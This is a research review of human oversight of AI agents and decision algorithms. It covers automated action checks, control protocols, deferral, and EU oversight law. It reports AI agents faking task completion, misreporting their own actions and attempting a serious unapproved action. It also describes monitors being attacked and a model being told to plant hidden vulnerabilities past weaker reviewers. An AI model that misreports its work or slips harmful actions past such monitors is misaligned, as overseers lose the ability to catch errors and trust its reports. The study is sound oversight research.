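The habits that failed in the laboratory are common among professionals. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports mid-2025 interviews with 17 developers, most of whom used agents every day. They began their oversight before the agent started work, by writing standing instructions, listing things it must never delete, drafting plans with it and splitting the work into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. They talked most about reviewing finished code, and they relied on shortcuts to get through it.

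One shortcut was to assume, as mentioned earlier, that an agent's plan shows what it really did. Another was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct, even though code with silent defects can pass them. Developers also skimmed summaries for anything odd, and tended to trust the agent when they did not know the subject. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Automation bias does the most harm in cases like this, because reviewers defer to the agent on the code they are least able to judge.

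Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary for handling the amount of work, not as laziness. Twelve of the developers worked at the researchers' company. Most gave their agents fairly small tasks, and longer tasks may call for different habits. The interviews also can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) adds that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when necessary review its approval requests less closely. A company that relies on both watching and approving may therefore get little more protection than it would from one of them.

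Science is a harder case because a result that looks correct is worth little if the method was wrong. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on ordinary jobs such as running an analysis or updating a file of results. The laboratory team runs the agents under fixed conditions and examines the outputs, logs and traces afterwards, rather than watching them work. Some agents appeared to finish a task, but closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut, misaligned the data or used a flawed reference.

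The laboratory could find these problems because it chose the tasks, set the criteria beforehand and could repeat each run. Someone delegating an analysis for the first time has none of those advantages. Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know the system's limits, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. They also expect more reliable agents to be harder to oversee, because long periods of success make people complacent. Their fieldwork illustrates these claims but does not measure how often reviewers miss an error. A later section covers whether overseers also lose the skills they need.

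### Evidence that does not come from the agent

In these studies, reviewers often checked the agent's work against something else the agent had produced. In the first Magentic-UI study, one person's pizza order went wrong this way. The agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to the shopping cart, and the user believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Both the log and the cart were on the screen, but only the cart was independent evidence, because a mistake in the agent's account could not change it.

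Sources of evidence differ in how much independence they offer:

| What the reviewer consults | Who or what produces it | What it can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| A summary or completed checklist | The agent | Steps that the agent wrongly reports as done |
| Tests that the agent wrote | The agent | Requirements that the agent misread |
| The project's existing tests | People who worked on it earlier | Requirements that no test covers |
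| The reviewer's own test, with the answer worked out first | The reviewer | Risks that the reviewer does not think of |
| The files, database or web page itself | The system the agent acts on | Effects in places the reviewer does not look |
| A raw log of commands and results | The software that runs the agent | Errors lost in the volume |

The automated check in Claude Code follows the same principle. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not get a dangerous step approved by arguing that it was safe, and found that putting the explanations and outputs back made the check worse at spotting actions that went too far. The drawback is that if the agent cancels a job by number, the check cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it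 up.

Facts about the surrounding system seem to help as well. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks attacking the check with synthetic examples. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the check more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the improved check caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than ordinary mistakes. Anthropic also made several changes at once, so we can't tell from this result how much each fact contributed.

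An approval prompt could show people the same kind of facts that the dry run did in the earlier database example. The software would have to get these facts from the repository or the database, since an agent that has confused two tables would describe the wrong one. The testers in Anthropic's study saw the text of the command, so their 13.6% catch rate applies to a fairly poor display. None of the studies above tested whether better information would raise that rate.

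The choice of reviewer can also make a review independent. People do sometimes stop the worst actions. In AISI's *Incident Report* from August 2026, a human reviewer caught and refused the most serious action that an agent under test had attempted, although AISI warned that several outcomes had narrowly depended on vigilance. That reviewer maintained the project the agent was trying to change and had not asked for the agent's help, unlike a developer waiting for her own agent to finish.

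Designers can also make an action's effects reversible, so that people can judge the action after seeing what it did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends checkpoints that let developers undo an agent's work, along with records of its actions that teams review alongside the code. Only 20% of the developers it covers logged or audited what their agents did. A checkpoint would have let the database developer restore her table after noticing that customers could no longer log in. It could not undo a sent email or a published password, so people need a warning before actions like these to have a chance of stopping them.

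## When should a system ask a person, and how should several people's answers be combined?

Asking a person takes their time, and they sometimes refuse a harmless action, so designers need a way to decide which actions to ask about.

### A rule for asking

If an agent acts without asking, the average loss is the chance of harm times the size of the loss. A reviewer removes part of that loss, in proportion to their catch rate. The agent should therefore ask when

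`chance of harm × loss × catch rate > cost of asking + cost of wrong refusals`

The last term is the chance that the action is harmless, times the share of harmless actions the reviewer refuses, times the loss from refusing one.

In the database example, suppose deleting the wrong table costs $20,000 and each prompt takes $1 of the developer's time. If she refuses 2% of harmless commands and each wrong refusal costs $50, refusals add about $1 per prompt, so the right-hand side is about $2. If she catches 80% of harmful commands, a prompt is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 1 in 8,000. The threshold rises to about 1 in 1,400 if she catches only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's study, and to 1 in 500 if she catches 5%.

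A designer can also block a kind of command outright. The average cost per command is then:

| Policy | Harm 1 in 10,000 | Harm 1 in 1,000 | Harm 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run without asking | $2.00 | $20.00 | $200 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 80% | $2.40 | $6.00 | $42 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 13.6% | $3.73 | $19.28 | $175 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 5% | $3.90 | $21.00 | $192 |
| Always block | $50.00 | $49.95 | $50 |

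When harm is very rare, even a good reviewer costs more than they save. If the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000, the good reviewer cuts the cost by more than two-thirds, while the one who catches 5% raises it slightly. At 1 in 100, both weak reviewers still save money compared with letting the command run, but blocking it costs less than a third as much as asking either of them. A low catch rate can therefore be a reason to ask less often when harm is rare, or to forbid the action when harm is more likely.

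The rule needs accurate inputs, so the estimate of the chance of harm should not come from the agent itself. The catch rate must apply to the actions that reach the person, which are harder to judge if an automated check has already removed the obvious ones. The rule also treats each prompt separately, although more prompts can lower the catch rate for all of them.

### Learning to defer

Whether a system should ask a person depends on which of them is more likely to be right, but many systems ask whenever their own confidence falls below a threshold. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of being right about one case and a 90% chance on another. With a threshold of 80%, it sends only the first case to a person. But if the person is right 60% of the time on cases like the first and 98% of the time on cases like the second, the system should have kept the first and sent the second.

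Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel described in 2018, trains a system to compare its own performance with a person's when deciding whether to answer a case. The training data include the correct answer to each case and the answer a person gave. If the system answers, it is penalized for its own errors. If it defers, it is penalized for the person's errors, plus a penalty for using their time. It learns to defer where the person's advantage outweighs the penalty for their time. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag treated "ask the person" as one more possible answer, so that an ordinary classifier could learn when to choose it.

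This requires many past answers from the people who will do the reviewing, and it assumes they will perform as they did before. Their performance may change because a person who used to see a mixture of cases now gets mostly hard ones. Seeing the AI's suggestion can also change their answers, and Shi and colleagues recommend that research on deferral account for this.

### The Oversight Game

Learning to defer treats the person as a fixed source of answers, but in practice people also decide how closely to look. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models both the agent's decision and the person's. At each step, an agent with a planned action chooses whether to act or ask, while the person chooses whether to trust or oversee. Neither sees the other's choice first.

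| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The planned action runs | The planned action runs |
| Agent asks | The planned action runs | The person can replace the action or shut the agent down |

Under Overman and Bayati's rule, a person watching the agent can intervene only if the agent asks. They chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention would be impossible or too expensive. Safety therefore depends on the agent's incentive to ask.

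Their main theorem is that if an agent benefits from switching from asking to acting at one point in a task, the switch cannot harm the person. The theorem requires the game between them to be a Markov potential game, in which a single function tracks what either player gains by changing only their own behaviour. It also requires that the person not benefit simply from being asked.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the players the same reward, with a large penalty for an unsafe action and small penalties for each question and each check. We then learn very little from the theorem, because anything that raises the agent's score raises the person's identical score. A second theorem is more useful for design. If the players have some way of never acting unsafely, one such way needs the least oversight, and neither player alone can reduce that oversight without giving up safety.

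The guarantee weakens when the players' rewards differ. Suppose each player's reward includes a private part of at most 0.1 per step, and each step counts 1% less than the one before. The agent could then benefit from a switch that lowers the person's total reward by up to 40 points. In Overman and Bayati's grid test, the penalty for an unsafe step is 50 points, so the guarantee would allow a loss nearly that large.

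In that test, an agent had learned an efficient route before the researchers put lava across it. The person could recognise immediate danger but did not know the way, and replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. After training, the agent asked and the person checked on about 28% of steps, and there were no violations. Each question and each check carried a penalty of 0.1. If a check always works, asking is worthwhile under the asking rule whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.4%, ignoring any loss from a detour.

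The larger test used 144 office and household tasks with vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On 30 tasks held back from training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer checked at 99.8% and 2.7%. But the "human" was a second language model, and the simulation always produced a safe outcome when the agent asked and the overseer checked. The results therefore show that two models can learn to coordinate when to ask and when to check, but they give no evidence about overseers who check and miss the problem.

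### Calibrated conservatism

A designer who cannot estimate the chance of harm could instead set a tolerable rate of harm and let the system adjust its caution as results come in. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method of this kind. The agent rates several possible actions, one of which is a safe default, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone. Weaker overseers then score every action. The system picks the action with the highest value of

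`agent's rating − caution × difference from the default`

The difference is the sum of the gaps between each overseer's score for the action and their score for the default. An overseer does not need to know what the agent should do, only to score a suspicious action differently from the default. Oddly, this also penalizes an action that the overseers like much better than the default.

After each action, the system updates its caution:

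`new caution = old caution + step size × (harm − target rate)`

Harm is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.3, each harmful action raises caution by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel out one harmful action, which matches the target rate of one in 20.

The guarantee follows from this arithmetic. Above some level of caution, which we can call the ceiling, the system always chooses the default, so harm stops and caution falls. Because caution can never rise more than one step above the ceiling, harmful actions cannot outnumber the target for long. After n actions,

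`share of harmful actions ≤ target + (1 + (ceiling − starting caution) / step size) / n`

If the ceiling is 3 and caution starts at zero, the system can take at most 11 more harmful actions than the target allows. At most 8.7% of its actions can be harmful after 300 actions, and at most 5.4% after 3,000. These limits hold even if an adversary chooses the situations.

The proof also depends on three other assumptions. The default action must be harmless, the overseers must score every other action at least slightly differently from the default, and the system must find out after each action whether harm occurred. Overman and Bayati extend the proof to reports that are delayed or contain random errors. If nobody ever discovers a harm, the system would still become less cautious, as if the action had been safe.

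The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a low-, a medium- and a high-effort patch for each, and half the time told it to hide a vulnerability in the high-effort patch. Ten copies of a weaker model reviewed the patches, each seeing only four random files from the project.

| Method | Patches with a planted vulnerability | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
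| Always the low-effort patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the high-effort patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but the overseers were not good enough to make it very useful. At a 5% target, it gained 2.3 of the 17 points between the safest policy and the most productive one. It would be useful to compare it with always choosing the medium-effort patch, which never contained a planted vulnerability.

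A target of 5% also means that the system keeps relaxing until about one action in 20 does harm. That might be acceptable for awkward phrasing in emails, but not for deleted databases. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. If the default is to ask a person, assuming that the default is harmless means assuming that the person catches every harmful action, as the Oversight Game's simulation does. Both approaches still require measuring how well people review.

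### When people and AI together beat either alone

The asking rule selects cases where a person adds enough to justify asking them. Complementarity also requires the person and the AI together to outperform the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

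People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. The result depended strongly on which one that was. When people were better, the combination beat both (0.46), and when the AI was better, it fell short of the AI (−0.54). One of the studies they discuss shows both patterns, with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

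| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, that is discouraging for scalable oversight, where the AI is better than the person by definition. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Results were better for tasks in which people created something than for those in which they chose between options. The average effect for creative tasks was positive (0.19), but it could have been due to chance.

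Most of those systems predate the wide use of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to find and analyse the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. That comparison was exploratory, and tasks that are easy to divide may differ in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so undetected extraction errors are possible.

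Shi and colleagues measured how much a combination could gain on their safety tasks. They compared the most common answer among three unaided raters with the answer of a Claude Sonnet model on 3,957 questions:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The AI alone was right 65.3% of the time, while an oracle that always knew whether to believe the AI or the person would reach 78.0%. The researchers tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and forms of assistance. Even with the best routing method for each combination chosen after seeing the results, the average result was 0.3 points worse than the better single source. When only one of the two is right, it is the AI 55% of the time, so a router has to choose between two almost equally reliable sources, and the available confidence scores only weakly indicated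 which was right.

People were less useful as a check on the AI when they had its help. On questions the AI got wrong, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they saw its three leading answers in random order. Accuracy fell by a similar amount with a method that split the question into parts, partly because the AI had usually filled in the parts already. On questions the AI got right, accuracy rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, so total accuracy barely changed, and looking at it alone would have hidden the loss. The researchers did not treat these comparisons as proof of cause and effect.

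People still had something to add that a second model did not, because their errors overlapped less with each AI's errors than two leading models' errors overlapped with each other. But the potential gain from adding a person is probably larger here than in most work, because Shi and colleagues excluded tasks that models already did well.

### A divided task: breast cancer screening

The strongest evidence for dividing work between people and AI comes from a Swedish trial of 105,934 women screened with mammograms between April 2021 and December 2022. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every scan. Half the women in the trial had this standard screening, and for the other half an AI system determined how many radiologists would read each scan.

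In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total, and one read each of the others. The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or higher, but the software hid these marks at first, and radiologists were told to read the scan before turning them on. They could see the risk score from the start, because the researchers wanted them to look harder at high-risk scans and be slower to flag low-risk ones.

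Radiologists made the final decision in both groups. They were told to recall women the AI ranked in about the top 1% of risk for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds two years of follow-up. Its main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

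| | AI-supported | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

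With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial counted an increase of up to 20% as no worse than standard screening, so the result meets that test, but it does not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

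The rates correspond to about 82 and 93 interval cancers. The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found between screenings. Some of the extra detections may be cancers that would otherwise have appeared at the next screening or later, and finding those early would be a benefit. Others may be harmless cancers that would never have needed treatment, and chance may also have put more cancers in one group. The extra invasive cancers were mostly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. Results from the next screening round should help distinguish between these explanations.

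The trial applies the reasoning behind the asking rule on a large scale, since a second reading is more useful where a missed cancer is more likely. Because the trial tested the risk scores, the marks and the allocation of readers together, it cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. No group had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial does not demonstrate complementarity in the strict sense. The programme also used only one AI product and one make of scanner, and most of its radiologists were experienced.

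### Votes, confidence and discussion

A system that asks several people needs a rule for combining their answers, and majority voting can be a bad choice for catching rare harm. Suppose three reviewers each refuse 40% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently:

| Rule | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40% | 2% |
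| Two of three must refuse | 35% | 0.1% |
| Any one refusal blocks | 78% | 5.9% |

A majority vote among three reviewers stops fewer harmful actions than a single reviewer, because each reviewer misses most of them and a block needs two votes. Letting any one of the three block an action nearly doubles the catch rate of a single reviewer, but it triples the wrong refusals and the amount of reviewing. The extra reviewers help much less if all three overlook the same kind of problem.

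Some reviewers deserve more weight than others. For yes-or-no questions with independent errors, the best weight for each person is

`weight = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))`

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one of the stronger reviewers outweighs five of the weaker ones combined. When the reviewers' accuracy is unknown, a designer may weight their answers by stated confidence instead, but this made little difference in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment.

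Assistance can also distort confidence. In Shi and colleagues' study, raters who worked through an AI's subtasks reported higher confidence, so a router that picked the more confident source chose them more often. The combined answers were about half a point less accurate than when raters worked unaided, but this difference could be due to chance.

Discussion can bring out a fact that only one person knows, but it can also spread a mistake. Collecting private answers first preserves the independent judgements and shows whether the discussion changed them. Discussion also takes up more of people's time, so it makes sense to reserve it for difficult cases. In the Swedish trial, radiologists could refer such cases to a consensus meeting, where two of them decided together. They referred 3.8% of women in the AI-supported group and 3.7% in the other group. Because both groups used the meetings,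 the comparison does not show whether discussion improved the decisions.

### Experts who can only rule an answer out

Voting assumes that each person can judge the whole question. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, introduced earlier, instead uses specialists who can only rule out wrong answers.

Each question has K options, with one specialist for each option. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer is the option in that person's field. A yes supplies the correct answer, and a no rules out one wrong option. Choosing at random makes every wrong option equally likely to be ruled out. Since every question has one correct option, the chance of a yes is always 1 in K, so the questions that receive a no are still a fair sample.

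Let A be the system's accuracy and q the share of its answers that specialists rule out. A correct answer is never ruled out. A wrong answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, so it matches the one ruled out with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore

`q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)`, which gives `A = 1 − (K − 1)q`

The paper counts the answers that avoid the ruled-out option instead. Their share is 1 − q, and its formula is

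`A = (K − 1)(1 − q) − (K − 2)`

Multiplying this out gives K − 1 − (K − 1)q − K + 2, which is again 1 − (K − 1)q.

The multiplication by K − 1 also magnifies errors. With 16 options, if q is one percentage point too high, the accuracy estimate is 15 points too low. Matching the precision of one ordinary label, which gives the correct answer, takes 1 + (K − 2)/A ruled-out labels. That is about 3.4 for a system that is 85% accurate on four options and 71 for one that is 20% accurate on 16 options.

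In the paper's test on medical abstracts in five categories, ruled-out labels gave an estimate of 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary labels. On 496 Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, ruled-out labels gave 10.8%, with a standard error of about 16 points, and ordinary labels gave 19.4%. The researchers used 15 ruled-out labels for each ordinary one, far fewer than 71. Combining both kinds of label usually gave steadier estimates than using either alone.

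No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers created the ruled-out labels from existing answer keys, so the right answer was never ruled out. Real specialists will sometimes make that mistake, and some problems will fall between two fields or outside all of them.

Random selection is useful for measuring a system, but the specialist in the field the system chose is better for checking a single answer. If a system diagnoses heart disease, the hospital should ask the cardiologist. With four possible diagnoses, each with its own specialist who never errs, a randomly chosen specialist would expose half of the system's wrong answers, either by ruling out its choice or by confirming another, while the specialist in the chosen field would expose all of them.

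## What do laws and public bodies ask of human overseers, and does it work?

Companies can usually decide whether a person checks an AI system's output. For some uses, European Union law requires that a person be able to step in, to protect the people the system affects. The EU's AI Act requires this for systems it classes as high-risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts making important decisions about individuals without real human involvement.

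### What EU law requires

The AI Act divides the work between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

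1. Understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when something is wrong.
2. Remain aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

When a system identifies people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data, the deployer also must not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst harm.

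The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate or require anyone to measure one. Technical standards may fill in some of the detail, and providers who follow the published standards will be presumed to comply, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

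None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to National Law Review, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them days before many were due to start. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses listed in the Act, which include hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A coding agent like the one in the database example would normally fall outside both groups.

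Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

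This gives companies a reason to add a person to the process, because the restriction covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on applying the rule, treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human intervention, so a person who only clicks "approve" would not be enough. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws still lack enough detail on the quality of oversight.

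Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that a proposed reform would no longer treat automated decisions as prohibited with limited exceptions. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped this change. Member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider reform in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the reform is not yet law.

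Rules for autonomous weapons are at an earlier stage. Governments agreed in November 2026 to begin drafting them but did not decide whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

### Do required overseers correct the system?

Laws like these assume that a person with the power to override a system will use it mostly when the system is wrong. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested this assumption on decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. Many American courts give judges a risk score, which estimates the chance that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Green and Chen built a similar score from five facts about each defendant, such as age and previous convictions. They paid 554 people online to estimate the same chance for 25 real defendants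 each, and showed only some of these participants the score. Courts had released all of the defendants, so the researchers knew whether each one had missed court or been arrested again.

Each estimate earned a reward of 1 minus its Brier score, which is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. For example, an estimate of 30% for someone who neither missed court nor was arrested earned 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The false positive rate below is the share of people with that outcome whom participants or the risk score rated as high-risk, using a 50% threshold.

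| Who made the estimate | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The score helped people, but they would have done better by copying it. Only 23.7% of those who saw it earned more than they would have by copying. More confident participants did slightly worse. People's opinions of the score's accuracy were not clearly related to its actual accuracy on their 25 cases, which matters because people need to be able to tell when a score is wrong to have a good basis for overriding it.

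The score was also weak. In the full dataset, 29.8% of released defendants missed court or were arrested. If the experiment's defendants did so at the same rate, a person who answered "30%" every time would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than people who were shown the score.

People also used the score differently depending on the defendant's race. When the score was higher than the estimates of people who had not seen it, its upward effect on participants' estimates was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants went above the score in 30% of their estimates for Black defendants and 22% of those for white defendants. Race had no significant effect on how often they did so once the researchers accounted for other facts, such as previous arrests. Participants apparently counted those arrests twice, since the score already included them.

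The participants were not judges, and race and gender were the only things they knew about a defendant that the score did not already use. A judge may hear something in court that the score leaves out. Evidence from real courts suggests that judges often override scores, but not that their overrides improve decisions. Green and Chen cite a study of Kentucky, which began requiring judges to consult risk scores in 2011. The scores recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants. The share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level. Racial disparities did not change.

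The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a set of sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

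About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make people less likely to follow the generic AI. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

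People often went against the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the AI would have earned most of them more. This weakened the effect of the generic AI's bias, but it weakened the effect of the fair AI's advice just as much. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice. They also write that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, but the paper's analysis found that people's preferences had no more influence with an AI than without one.

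The pay scheme rewarded participants for picking good performers but not for treating applicants equally, which may have weakened the warning. Real employers often set similar incentives, though. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted better guidance on when to override the AI.

People follow biased advice more often in some settings. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) reports a rate far above 55%. *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* (HRD) describes a University of Washington experiment in which people picked three of five candidates, four of them equally qualified. When candidates are equally good, following the AI seems to do the employer no harm, so people have less reason to question it.

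### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) surveys policies that restrict fully automated decisions, stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, or require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that the evidence from studies supports none of these policies, because people can't reliably correct an algorithm's errors and biases.

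His second argument is that an oversight rule can legitimise a flawed system without making it safer. A government that assumes a caseworker will catch mistakes may adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected as too unreliable. The vendor and the officials who bought the algorithm also face less pressure to answer for the harm it does, since a person had the final say.

Green proposes that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision, then show evidence that the planned oversight works, and let the public review both before going ahead. This would shift the burden of proof to agencies, which could no longer just name an overseer and assume that the problem was solved.

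One reply to Green's argument is that human involvement has purposes besides accuracy. A person who has lost a benefit may want someone to hear an explanation that the form had no room for, and Article 22's right to contest a decision is partly for this. Green's argument does not count against such appeals, where the affected person can supply new information. It is much stronger against review by an official who sees the same data as the algorithm and has two minutes to approve its answer.

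### Responsibility without power

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, collected cases of failed oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). In one case, Polish job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were formally allowed to override the algorithm, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear rules on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

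In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and produced debt notices. Employees were responsible for checking the notices, but management set targets for how many they issued, and many went out without proper review. More training would have helped little, because the employees had good reason to think their employer did not want them to stop the notices.

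When a system with a human overseer fails, investigators can easily blame the overseer as the last person to handle it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The car part protects passengers, but the overseer protects the organisation that built or bought the system.

The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car, in Arizona in 2018, shows how hard it can be to divide responsibility. The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television programme on her phone when the car hit Elaine Herzberg. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted the driver 0.2 seconds before the collision. A car travelling at 40 miles an hour covers less than four metres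 in that time.

The driver shared the blame because she had neglected her job. But American investigators also found that Uber had done too little to make sure its drivers stayed attentive, and people are known to be bad at watching a car that rarely needs help. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

### Authority, time, training and tests

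The EDPS argues that investigators should ask why the system and procedures let an error through before asking why the overseer missed it. Its conditions for effective oversight are similar to those of Gaube and colleagues. An organisation controls much of what these conditions require, since it builds or buys the interface, sets the workload and decides what to reward.

In May 2026, the EDPS turned its advice into a list of measures that EU institutions can use to assess themselves. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes these:

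| What the overseer needs | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Authority | Let overseers halt the whole system if they suspect a wider fault, without fear of reprisal |
| Time | Cap the number of cases per shift, and give overseers no other tasks while they review |
| Training | Practise on known failures, and revise the oversight procedure when the system changes |
| Practice | Test regularly how well people decide without the system |
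| Fair treatment after a failure | Look for root causes instead of someone to blame |

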